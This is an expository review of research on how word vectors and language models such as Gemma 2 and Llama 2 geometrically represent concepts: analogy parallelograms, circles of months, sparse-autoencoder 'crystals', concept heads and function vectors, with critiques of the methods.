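As evidence, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared 14 categories of analogy on Wikipedia. Accuracy was higher where the shifted PMI varied less between word pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. It was 95.4% for capitals of well-known countries but only 9.2% for currencies. However, the capital pairs also appear together far more often, with a median of about 3,400 times compared with 19 for the currency pairs. The test also excluded the input words as possible answers. Across random word pairs, the correlation between the negative of shifted PMI and squared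 distance was 0.50, which leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

The deletion experiment is a harder problem for this theory. The shifted PMI of king and queen depends on how often the two words appear together, and has no finite value if they never do. Yet the analogy still holds after their co-occurrences are deleted. The theorem assumes that word vectors reproduce every shifted PMI value exactly, but real vectors have too few dimensions to do this, so the theorem leaves out the compression that makes the parallelogram robust.

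Allen and Hospedales started from paraphrases instead. In their sense, king paraphrases the set {man, royal} if seeing king and seeing both other words lead one to expect the same neighbours. For the analogy, the pair {queen, man} must paraphrase {king, woman}. They proved that

queen = king − man + woman + paraphrase error + dependence error.

The paraphrase error measures how differently the two pairs predict their neighbours. The dependence error compares how strongly the two words in each pair are linked to each other. This second error can be small even if both links are strong, because they cancel.

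This account needs weaker assumptions than that of Ethayarajh and colleagues. It assumes that every small set of words has some chance of appearing together, that the context vectors span the space, and that compression approximately preserves sums. Allen and Hospedales did not prove that word2vec's training satisfies the last assumption. The equation holds whether or not the errors are small, so they must be measured to know how much it explains. Allen and Hospedales measured them for king and queen in a small corpus, where the total error was smallest for queen. Ethayarajh and colleagues object that there is no systematic evidence beyond such cases. The attribute model is less general, but it makes testable predictions about dimension, logarithms and deleted pairs.

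### Circles from continuous attributes

Many attributes have more than two values, and some have a continuous range. A month has a position in the year, and a city has a latitude and a longitude. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between their positions, which they call translation symmetry. For months, this means April and June appear together about as often as October and December, after allowing for how common each month is.

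Every row of the 12 × 12 table of months is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves around the calendar, cos(nθ) and sin(nθ), where θ is the month's angle on a clock face and n is the number of cycles per year. The sine and cosine with the same n have equal eigenvalues. In the Wikipedia counts, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with the time between months, which gives the slowest waves the largest eigenvalues. Each month's first two coordinates are therefore

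(a cos θ, a sin θ),

which puts the months on a circle in the right order. Faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. Historical years do not wrap around, so the same argument gives an open curve. A two-valued attribute is the smallest case: on a calendar with only two months, the waves are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same two patterns that produced the parallelogram.

The analogy test would not detect a circle of months, even though a circle is as regular as a parallelogram. The step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August, so "one month later" has no constant difference vector.

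Karkada and colleagues calculated word vectors from the eigenvectors of a table of values very close to PMI, using 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, much as the theory predicted. The curve had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers so heavily that the symmetry in the co-occurrence statistics breaks down there. The kinks are good evidence for the theory because they appear where the statistics depart from that symmetry.

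Karkada and colleagues also repeated the deletion experiment by setting all co-occurrences between months to chance level. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which appears more often near December than near August. A co-occurrence table of only the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, replaced the seasonal words, the order was lost. They also combined the two theories in a single model of text. It showed that seasons and binary attributes occupy separate dimensions, so circles and parallelograms can coexist.

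### From word vectors to transformers

The same study compared its predictions with activations in Gemma 2 2B, taken at the end of prompts such as "The month of the year is April". The months again formed a circle and the years an open curve. As predicted, the American states' coordinates along the main directions of variation changed slowly across the map. This was true both in Gemma 2 2B and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole sentences into vectors.

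These comparisons rely mostly on plots looking alike, and the activations also contained distractor directions. For the states, Karkada and colleagues left out Gemma's first component because it separated two-token names, such as New York, from the rest. Years ending in the same digits had similar activations because Gemma processes numbers digit by digit.

The proofs cover only word vectors, not how a transformer uses context to change a vector. For example, "May" on its own lies off the circle of months in both word vectors and Gemma, because it is also a verb. When Gemma is given a prompt about months, this distortion fades from layer to layer. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of this correction. They argue that pairwise statistics should still matter because other studies found that language models learn such simple correlations before more complex ones.

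*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) presents a related theory of next-token prediction, the task on which language models train, and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the data's statistics. It too relies on a network much simpler than a transformer. Neither the binary nor the continuous theory covered hierarchies, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the approach to them.

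Karkada and colleagues have not shown that co-occurrence causes the circle in Gemma, because they deleted the month pairs from the Wikipedia table, not from a language model's training data. The evidence is even weaker for parallelograms, since Liu and colleagues' result on activations was largely negative.

The theories show that pairwise counts and compression are enough to produce both shapes, without any reasoning about royalty or the calendar. Finding such a shape in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model has learned more about the concepts than these counts contain. The model may still use the shape, and researchers have tested this for the circle of weekdays by intervening on activations.

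## The search for crystals in Gemma 2 and its sparse features

The king–queen test uses relations that researchers chose in advance. Li and colleagues instead tried to find relations from the vectors themselves. Their paper appeared as a preprint in October 2024 and in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025. According to its abstract, the concepts in sparse autoencoder dictionaries include "crystals", whose faces are parallelograms or trapezoids. The paper also covers larger groups of features and the overall shape of the dictionary, but its claim about relations between individual concepts concerns the crystals.

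### Clustering difference vectors

If a model represents "capital of" as a single direction, then Vienna − Austria, Bern − Switzerland and Havana − Cuba should all point roughly that way. Among the differences between all pairs of concepts, they should form a dense group. The search for such groups has four steps:

1. Choose a set of vectors, either the decoder vectors of an SAE or activations of the model itself.
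2. Compute the difference between every two of them.
3. To look for trapezoids, rescale every difference to length one, so that only its direction counts. To look for parallelograms, leave the lengths as they are.
4. Sort the differences into clusters with an algorithm called K-means, and check whether each cluster corresponds to a relation.

K-means starts with k provisional centres. It assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Any two difference vectors in a tight cluster should be opposite sides of a trapezoid or parallelogram.

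The SAEs that Li and colleagues used have 16,384 features, which form about 134 million pairs. If the dictionary had one feature for each of 200 countries and one for each of their capitals, only 200 of the pairwise differences, or about one in 670,000, would link a country to its own capital. With 1,000 clusters, the average cluster would contain 134,000 differences. K-means minimises the total squared distance between the vectors and their cluster centres, so a group of 200 has almost no influence on where the centres go. The algorithm also puts every vector in a cluster, whether or not the data contain natural groups.

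K-means also tends to group differences that share an endpoint, such as Bern − Switzerland, Bern − piano and Bern − yellow, because they are only about 60° apart even when the vectors are random. Such a cluster reflects no relation, and any two of its differences form a triangle rather than a four-sided face. A random dictionary would contain these clusters too, so it would make a useful baseline.

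An exact parallelogram among SAE features must be a rectangle, because the decoder vectors all have length one and so lie on a sphere. The four corners of a parallelogram lie in a plane, a plane cuts a sphere in a circle, and any parallelogram with its corners on a circle is a rectangle. The two relations must therefore be at right angles. Rescaling four activations to length one would generally destroy any slanted parallelogram they formed.

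### From SAE features to activations

Li and colleagues report that their initial search for crystals among SAE features "found mostly noise". Given the problems above, this is only weak evidence that there are no such crystals.

To find out what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues turned to activations in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, where many SAE features correspond to a single token and have decoder vectors that are often closely related to the model's activations. Instead of searching blindly, they used word pairs with known relations, such as countries and capitals, from a dataset other researchers had built to study function vectors. Even among these activations, most candidate sets of four words were far from forming a parallelogram or trapezoid. The differences formed tight clusters only after they were filtered with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a method that uses the relation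 labels.

| Vectors | Relations known in advance | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder vectors | No | None | Mostly noise |
| Activations | Yes | None | Usually far from parallelograms or trapezoids |
| Activations | Yes | LDA | Much tighter clusters and better shapes |

The journal version distinguishes "model crystals", made of activations, from "SAE crystals", made of decoder vectors. All the positive evidence is for model crystals. The abstract still attributes the crystals to the SAE dictionaries, as it did in the preprint, but the paper reports no result for SAE decoder vectors with the LDA filter, which would be needed to support that claim.

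Later descriptions repeat the abstract's claim. *Sparsification and Reconstruction from the Perspective of Representation Geometry* (2025) includes parallelograms among the structures that SAEs have revealed, crediting "Li et al." A summary by IAIFI, an AI and physics research institute listed among the original paper's affiliations, describes "crystals encoding logical relationships between words" as one of the discoveries.

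SAE features may form few crystals even if the model's activations contain them. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction but not a coherent arrangement of the features. It finds that recovering shapes afterwards from groups of features is possible but unreliable, partly because some features respond to several unrelated things. An SAE might also represent "queen" as the sum of a royal feature and a female feature. The step from male to female would then itself be a feature, and the SAE might have no separate features for king and queen to serve as corners.

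### How word length hides a relation

Li and colleagues attribute the poorly formed shapes among activations to "distractor features". In the journal version, they define these as features unrelated to the meaning of the text. Their main example is word length, which dominates the first principal component of the differences at layer 0.

A two-dimensional example shows why this matters. Suppose the first coordinate of a difference vector records the relation "capital of", and the second records the change in word length. Havana has two more letters than Cuba, and Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland. The differences are

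- Cuba to Havana: (1, +2)
- Switzerland to Bern: (1, −7)

Their dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−7) = −13. Dividing by the product of their magnitudes, √5 × √50, gives a cosine of about −0.82. The two differences point in nearly opposite directions, although the relation is identical. If we delete the length coordinate, both differences become 1 and their cosine is also 1.

A distractor can also make unrelated pairs look similar. Going from "enormous" to "tiny" has nothing to do with capitals, but it makes the word four letters shorter, so the difference is (0, −4). Its cosine with the difference from Switzerland to Bern is 0.99. A clustering algorithm would group "enormous" and "tiny" with Switzerland and Bern, and put Cuba and Havana in a different cluster.

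A distractor does more harm when its scale is larger. If each letter counted for a tenth as much, the capital differences would be (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.7), and their cosine would rise to 0.69. Length dominates the first component at layer 0, so its scale there is probably large.

Word length is a good example of a distractor because researchers can measure it without knowing whether removing it improves the clusters. The journal version adds that some other distractors did not correspond to any obvious linguistic property. It also presents its explanation for the poor shapes as a belief, whereas the preprint claimed to have "found" the reason. This caution is sensible because if researchers can call any direction a distractor whenever removing it tightens the clusters, almost no result could count against the hypothesis that crystals are hidden underneath. A stricter test would remove only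 the direction that predicts token length and measure how much the parallelograms improve.

### What LDA does

LDA starts with difference vectors that already have labels, in this case the relation that each word pair illustrates. It summarises the vectors with two covariance matrices, which describe how data vary in every direction. The between-group matrix B describes how the averages of the relations differ from each other. The within-group matrix W describes how differences for the same relation vary around their own average:

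B = (1/N) Σ_r n_r (m_r − m)(m_r − m)ᵀ

W = (1/N) Σ_r Σ_(i in r) (x_i − m_r)(x_i − m_r)ᵀ

Here x_i is a difference vector, N is the number of differences, n_r is the number for relation r, m_r is their average and m is the average of all N. For a direction v, the variance between groups is vᵀBv and the variance within groups is vᵀWv. LDA looks for the direction with the highest ratio,

vᵀBv / vᵀWv,

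then for the next best direction, and so on. With R relations, at most R − 1 directions are needed to capture all the differences between the averages. Li and colleagues treat the variation between groups as signal and the variation within groups as noise, and keep only the directions with the best ratio of the two.

To see how this removes length, add two past-tense pairs to the capitals. Real differences would not have exactly the same value on the relation coordinate, so suppose they vary a little:

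| Pair | Relation | "Capital of" | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba to Havana | Capital | 1.1 | +2 |
| Switzerland to Bern | Capital | 0.9 | −7 |
| go to went | Past tense | 0.1 | +2 |
| eat to ate | Past tense | −0.1 | 0 |

The variances along the two axes are then:

| Axis | Total variance | Between groups | Within groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Capital of" | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 25 |
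| Change in length | 13.69 | 3.06 | 10.63 | 0.29 |

Length accounts for 98% of the total variance, so the first principal component lies almost along the length axis, and a plot of that component would not show the relation. LDA instead maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Its best direction is within 2° of the "capital of" axis, and the two capital pairs are close together along it, far from the two verbs.

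Li and colleagues show the same contrast for real differences at layers 0 and 12. The relations overlap in plots of the principal components but form much tighter clusters in plots of the LDA directions. Li and colleagues conclude that distractors can hide existing crystals.

### Why LDA can separate arbitrary groups

The main weakness of this result is that the LDA plots show the same labelled pairs that Li and colleagues used to fit the directions.

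Three difference vectors in two dimensions are enough to show how such a plot can mislead. Take Cuba to Havana at (1, 2), Switzerland to Bern at (1, −7) and eat to ate at (0, 0). The first coordinate separates the two capital pairs from the verb, with values of 1, 1 and 0. Now suppose someone mislabels the data and puts Cuba and Havana in the same group as the verb. The combination

2 × (first coordinate) − (second coordinate)

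has the values 0, 9 and 0. It places the two members of the false group at exactly the same point and Switzerland to Bern far away. The false grouping looks just as perfect as the true one.

LDA can do the same for any grouping of N vectors in general position if they have at least N − 1 dimensions. It can place all the members of each group at a single point, which makes the variance within groups zero and the ratio infinite. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, so this is possible with up to 2,305 word pairs. With more pairs, the groups no longer collapse to points, but a flat boundary is still more likely than not to perfectly separate a random division of the pairs into two groups until there are about 4,600 pairs.

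A plot of tight clusters after LDA therefore needs a control. Li and colleagues report neither held-out pairs nor permuted labels for this step, although they used both controls in their separate analysis of larger feature clusters. The two controls would test different things.

A held-out test would fit LDA to some of the pairs from each relation, including country to capital, and then apply the same directions to the remaining pairs. If Havana − Cuba fell into the capital cluster without being used in the fit, the model would have a direction for the relation that extends beyond the fitted words. The fitted and held-out pairs should not share any words, because a word like Cuba might also appear in another relation, such as country to currency.

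To test with permuted labels, one would assign the relation names to the word pairs at random, refit LDA, measure how tight the clusters are, and repeat this many times. This would show how much tightness comes from overfitting alone. If the real labels gave no tighter clusters than the random ones, the plots would not be evidence of crystals.

Even passing both tests would leave a simpler explanation open. Let u be the average vector of the countries and v the average vector of the capitals. Country i is then u + p_i and its capital is v + q_i, where p_i and q_i are whatever distinguishes them from the average. The difference between them is

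(v − u) + (q_i − p_i).

For a true parallelogram, q_i must be close to p_i, so that the second part nearly vanishes. Whatever distinguishes Austria from Switzerland must also distinguish Vienna from Bern. But LDA suppresses the second part even when it is large, and keeps v − u, which is the same for the wrong pair Austria and Bern. A tight cluster could therefore simply mean that Gemma separates cities from countries, a distinction that would also hold for held-out words. One could test this by pairing every country with another country's capital and repeating the analysis. Equally tight clusters would show that the result did not depend on the correct pairing.

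### The silhouette scores

Li and colleagues do give one measure of cluster quality, the silhouette score. For a vector i, let a_i be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and let b_i be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is

s_i = (b_i − a_i) / max(a_i, b_i),

averaged over all vectors. It is 1 if every group has collapsed to its own point, about 0 if the groups overlap, and negative if vectors tend to be closer to another group than to their own. At a score of 0.5, a typical vector is twice as far from the nearest other group as from its own.

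The paper plots this score against the number of LDA dimensions, from 2 to 10, for layers 0 and 12 only. Li and colleagues do not state the values in the text, but the plot's vertical axis runs from about −0.1 to 0.5. They interpret the plot as evidence that the relations are easier to separate at layer 12, where the model has begun to form concepts, than at layer 0.

These scores are evidence against the worst case of overfitting, in which LDA collapses every relation to a point, because the score would then have been 1 for any number of dimensions. One possible reason it didn't collapse them is that there were more word pairs than dimensions. Another is that the software discarded directions with no variation within groups, as some LDA programs do. Overfitting could still have raised the scores, but we can't tell by how much without a comparison to permuted labels.

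The gap between the layers is better evidence than the height of either curve. If Li and colleagues used the same word pairs at both layers, the numbers of examples and dimensions were the same, so overfitting should have raised both curves about equally. The gap suggests that layer 12 contains more information about the relations, or at least about the kinds of words in them, but it does not show that this information takes the form of parallelograms.

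### Measurements without a fitted filter

Some activations form clear parallelograms without any filter. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) built sentences from the template "the … will … the …", with 77 occupations as subjects and objects and five verbs. It compared sentences that differ only in the subject. In ModernBERT, a model that turns sentences into vectors, the difference vectors for analogous changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.89.

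Zhang and McCoy explain this with a theory in which a sentence vector is a sum of terms, one for each word in its grammatical position. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" as the subject subtracts one term, adds another and leaves the terms for the verb and the object unchanged, so the difference vector is the same in every sentence. Their analogy tests kept the input sentences among the possible answers, which avoids the problem Linzen found in the word-vector test.

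This makes the success less relevant to king and queen than it first seems. The same two words change places in both sentences, so a distractor such as word length changes by the same amount in each and cannot distort the parallelogram. The parallelogram would appear even if "actor" and "linguist" had random vectors, so it is evidence about how the model combines words into sentences and does not require the words themselves to be regularly arranged.

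Relations between different words give a less tidy result. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They avoided fitted mappings because these can find structure that isn't there in high dimensions. For each concept, they averaged the model's activations over texts that express it and subtracted the average over texts that do not. They then compared the difference vectors for 18 words about water, such as ice and steam, with those for temperatures in degrees.

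If the model had one direction for "warmer", the step from icy water to boiling water should be parallel to the step from 1 °C to 100 °C. At layer 10, the average cosine between matching steps was 0.07, and it stayed below 0.09 at every layer, so the four concepts are far from forming a trapezoid. Even among the water words, the average cosine between two warming steps was only 0.16.

The two sets nevertheless had similar internal patterns. Cowley and colleagues measured the cosine distance between every pair of steps within each set and asked whether steps that were similar among the water words were also similar among the temperatures. The rank correlation was 0.62. When they shuffled which water word went with which temperature, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 in only 5% of shuffles. None of 5,000 shuffles matched the real result for Celsius.

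The average of the shuffles is well above zero because steps with a common endpoint are similar however the words are paired. The same effect would produce meaningless clusters in a K-means search. In the paper's other tests, which compared war with argument, food with ideas, size with importance, and different professions with one another, the shuffles' 95th percentile was between 0.54 and 0.87. A correlation of 0.5 between two such patterns could therefore look strong and still be no better than chance.

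All three metaphors beat their shuffled baselines, and the result held in two larger models, OLMo 3.1 32B and Qwen3-32B. However, the food and ideas result at layer 10 was no longer significant when Cowley and colleagues removed one poorly estimated pair, and only two of ten comparisons between professions succeeded. Many of the vectors for single temperatures had little effect when added to the model's activations, so they may be poor estimates of those concepts.

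Cowley and colleagues also compared the sparse features of matching concepts, using the same collection of SAEs as Li and colleagues. Boiling water and 100 °C shared none of their 20 strongest features, so a shared feature for "very hot" is unlikely to be what connects the two sets.

Two sets of words can form the same pattern without having any parallel sides. For example, three water words could lie at (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and three temperatures at (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Both sets form the same right-angled triangle, but every step in one is orthogonal to every step in the other. Clustering the difference vectors would not group the matching steps, so a search for crystals would miss this kind of regularity however well it removed the distractors.

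## Word arithmetic inside Llama 2

The filter that Li and colleagues applied to Gemma 2 used relation labels, so it could have produced tight clusters from arbitrary groups of words. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) instead built a filter from the weights of Llama 2 7B and tested it on sums such as Athens − Greece + China. The word nearest to the sum was the correct capital in 80% of cases after filtering, compared with 47% for the raw activations.

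### Attention heads as linear maps

An attention head is a component of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. At each token, a head calculates how much weight to give to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights α_i add up to 1. It then adds this vector to the token's residual stream:

output = Σ_i α_i O V x_i

Here x_i is the activation of token i. The value matrix V reduces its 4,096 coordinates to 128, and the output matrix O maps the result back to 4,096. The weights α_i depend on the text, but O and V are fixed once training ends.

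If an attention head puts all its attention weight on one token, it multiplies that token's activation by the matrix OV. OV therefore determines what information the head can copy, and two activations that differ only in a direction that V maps to zero produce the same output.

### Heads that copy meanings and heads that copy tokens

Induction heads help models continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence and copying what came next. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two types. Suppose a model splits "waxwing" into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and "w" has just appeared for the second time. A token induction head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes that token more likely. A concept induction head attends to the end of the earlier word, where models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word, and copies the word as a whole.

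To find these heads, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts with random tokens, a name, and then the same random tokens again, so the model should predict the name next. They also wrote prompts with the same ending but nothing earlier to copy. They ran the model on the second kind of prompt, but replaced one head's output at the last token with that head's output from the first kind of prompt.

A head's concept score is the resulting rise in the probability of the name's second token, which the model predicts one step later. A head that affects this token is probably carrying the whole name. The names were 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. The token score uses random tokens in place of the name and measures the rise in the probability of the first one. The heads with the highest concept scores were mostly different from those with the highest token scores.

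Disabling the top concept heads made Llama 2 worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying. Disabling the top token heads made it fail to copy nonsense, although it could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, it tended to paraphrase sentences it should have copied.

Feucht and colleagues also took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". In the talk *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, Feucht (2026) said this kind of intervention works almost 40% of the time, close to the model's normal accuracy at translating from Japanese to Chinese.

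### Athens − Greece + China

The analogy test has four steps:

1. Put each word after a fixed phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and take the activation of its last token at some layer.
2. Multiply the activation by L, the sum of the matrices OV for the top 80 concept heads. Feucht and colleagues call L the "concept lens".
3. Compute L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China.
4. Find the nearest of the transformed vectors for all the words in the task. The answer is correct only if this word is Beijing.

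The "token lens" is the same sum over the top 80 token heads. Feucht and colleagues compared both lenses with raw activations and with the sum over all 1,024 heads. They used the 14 standard categories of word2vec questions and tasks from a study of function vectors.

The concept lens worked best for capitals and for family words such as uncle and aunt. For capitals, it was as accurate as the model itself was when given five examples and asked for the answer directly. The token lens worked best for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Feucht and colleagues reported that its accuracy on this task was about 80%, compared with about 30% for raw activations. Both lenses could handle plural nouns, but only the token lens could handle verb forms such as search and searches.

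The reversal between meaning and spelling is the best control in the paper. If the concept lens made all vector arithmetic easier, it should have helped with "dancing" as much as with "Beijing". The sum over all heads is a weaker control, and it did at least as well as either lens on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

All the methods should fail on opposites, as Feucht and colleagues expected. A constant step from "possible" to "impossible" would also have to lead from "impossible" back to "possible", so it would have to equal its own negative, which is true only of zero.

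The test seems to have kept the input words as possible answers, because many of the wrong answers were input words. This makes a correct answer more informative than in the usual word2vec test, which excludes them. Let u be the step from Greece to Athens and v the step from China to Beijing. Adding u to China gives a point at distance ‖u‖ from China and ‖u − v‖ from Beijing. In straight-line distance, this point is therefore closer to Beijing than to China only if ‖u − v‖ is less than ‖u‖. If the two steps are equally long, their cosine must be above 0.5.

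The test also avoids a weakness of the LDA plots, which could show tight clusters merely because cities differ from countries. In this test, the answer must be Beijing rather than another capital, so the vectors must also encode which capital belongs to which country.

The only possible answers are the words in the task, so the currency task, with 30 countries, has at most 60. The test also lacks a nearest-neighbour baseline like Linzen's, so Beijing could be the top answer partly because its vector is already the closest of the capitals' to China's.

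### How independent the filter is

Unlike LDA, the concept lens has no parameters fitted to the word pairs in the test. Its weights come from the model's training, and its heads were selected using only their copying scores. Even if some of the CounterFact names are places, these scores contain no information about which capital goes with which country. The number of heads, 80, came from the translation experiments.

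Some choices did depend on the analogy tasks, because Feucht and colleagues chose a phrase for each task and took the headline accuracies from the best layer. Choosing among 32 layers could slightly inflate the scores, but this applies to the raw activations too. These choices leave much less room for overfitting than LDA does.

More importantly, there is no comparison with 80 randomly chosen heads. The sum over all heads can't serve as this control because it includes more than 12 times as many matrices, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depends on these particular heads. The experiment also covers only one model, from 2023.

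The lens does not isolate a separate "semantic subspace" either. Its matrix L has full rank, which means that it is invertible and removes no information, so Feucht said that it can't be projecting onto a true subspace. Full rank is possible because, although each head can pass on only 128 dimensions, 80 heads together can pass on up to 10,240, more than the 4,096 available.

L stretches some directions much more than others, and accuracy stayed about the same when only the 256 most stretched directions were kept. For this test, Feucht and colleagues' code used the layer where raw activations worked best, so the choice of layer did not favour the lens.

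An invertible linear map cannot turn four points into an exact parallelogram unless they already form one. It can only change how much each part of the mismatch counts towards the distance, and the lens probably gives less weight to distractors such as word length. This reweighting is justified because the model's own heads weight the directions in this way.

That justification is only partial, because Llama 2 never applies L as a whole. The 80 heads are in different layers, and each normally receives the activation from its own layer. Feucht and colleagues apply all of them to an activation from a single layer, on the grounds that activations in the middle layers are largely interchangeable. They also do the subtraction outside the model, so the result shows that a rough parallelogram exists but not that the model uses it.

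### Vectors that trigger a task

To show that a model uses a structure, researchers have to intervene on its computation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as finding a word's opposite, followed by a new word. They averaged each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts. They then ran the model on prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

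A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects over all tasks. For GPT-J, an older model with 448 heads, Todd and colleagues used the top ten. They added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only words that the model gets right when given ten correct examples.

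| Model | No examples | With function vector | Shuffled examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with the opposite of x 1.5% of the time on its own and 55.2% of the time with the function vector for opposites.

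A function vector is different from the vector b − a in an analogy, although both are added in the same way and Li and colleagues also call a shared difference vector a function vector. A function vector can make the model produce opposites, but adding a constant difference cannot, because the same step would have to lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" to "hot". Later layers must therefore use the function vector as an instruction and compute the answer from the word itself. This also explains why function vectors lose most of their effect when added in late layers, where little computation remains. The fact that function vectors work is therefore not evidence that words and answers form parallelograms.

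*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors came mainly from the colon just before an answer, and that attempts to make them work without examples in Gemma 3 failed.

The method does not settle which heads to use. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranked heads by how far their output on a task departs from their average output on ordinary text, which requires no search over interventions. For one group of language tasks, only two of its top ten heads were among the ten that Todd and colleagues' method selected, but the sum of its heads' outputs scored 0.40, compared with 0.27 for theirs. If quite different sets of heads can work, random sets are worth testing too, including for the concept lens.

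Concept heads and function-vector heads have different effects in translation. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, and the model translated the German word into English instead of Russian. Inserting the outputs of concept heads changed the word's meaning but left the output in Russian. The two kinds of head are not completely separate, though, because the same head ranks first on both the concept and function-vector scores in Llama 2 7B and in Llama 3 8B.

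### Additive steps in later layers

In some tasks, models seem to add a nearly constant vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters as they completed patterns from examples. For capital cities, past tenses and capital letters, a key step was often a simple addition by the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one such vector to the activation for Poland produces Warsaw.

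Feucht and colleagues speculate that this vector may be the same as Athens − Greece after the concept lens is applied, since it appears in later layers, after the concept heads have acted. That would connect the parallelogram to a step in the model's own computation. They have not tested this, which would require adding Athens − Greece to the model's activations and checking whether Poland becomes Warsaw.

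Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, explain how training could produce such a step. In a simplified version of their model of text, a question word, such as a country's name, has the vector 0.1a + b, where a stands for the task, here "capital of", and b identifies the country. The answer has the vector a + b. The vectors a and b are perpendicular and equally long, and −b stands for the alternative to b.

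Adding the task vector a to the question word gives 1.1a + b, which has a cosine of 0.999 with the right answer, a + b, but only 0.05 with the wrong answer, a − b. Bu and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer trained on questions and answers in sentence form learns to find the task vector from the examples and add it to the question word. If it trains only on lists of word pairs, it memorises features of the individual words and fails.

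The proof assumes the parallelogram structure, in which a question word and its answer differ by nearly the same vector for every pair in a task. It shows that training can find and use this structure, but not that the structure exists in real text. Bu and colleagues limit their claim to some factual tasks with one-token answers.

### Arithmetic on numbers and months

A successor head is an attention head that turns an item in a sequence into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday or 5 into 6. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers studied one in Pythia 1.4B in detail by training an SAE on the vectors that the model's first feed-forward network produces for numbers, months and other ordered words.

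The SAE had features for the last digit of a number. The feature for 2, for example, was active for 2, 32, "second", "twelve" and "February". Gould and colleagues subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth", added the feature for 7, and applied the successor head. The result was "eighth", as if the input had been "seventh".

This arithmetic worked in 53% of cases for months and, when the new digit was larger than the old one, in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29. It usually failed when the new digit was smaller, because the head is generally biased toward larger numbers and the digit features do not account for that bias. It also failed for days of the week and letters. The test covers only the path through this one head, so it does not show how often the whole model would change its answer.

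The digit features are probably not an artefact of the SAE. Gould and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier to recognise the last digit of numerals, and its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the SAE features. The classifier also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 number words, days, months and letters that were not in its training data.

Successor heads show another way a model can use a regular shape. When months lie on a circle, the step from one month to the next keeps changing direction, but a single matrix that rotates the circle by 30° would move every month to the next. An attention head can apply such a matrix because its OV circuit is a linear map. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a related mechanism in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where a group of neurons uses circular representations of numbers for addition, including in questions about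 days and months.

### How context moves concepts

A constant step also assumes that a change of context moves every concept in the same way. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this on base models from six families. They put each of about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that emphasised the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, feelings or general knowledge. They then subtracted each word's activation in the neutral sentence from its activation in each of the other five.

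The first principal component explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in these displacements. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less than others.

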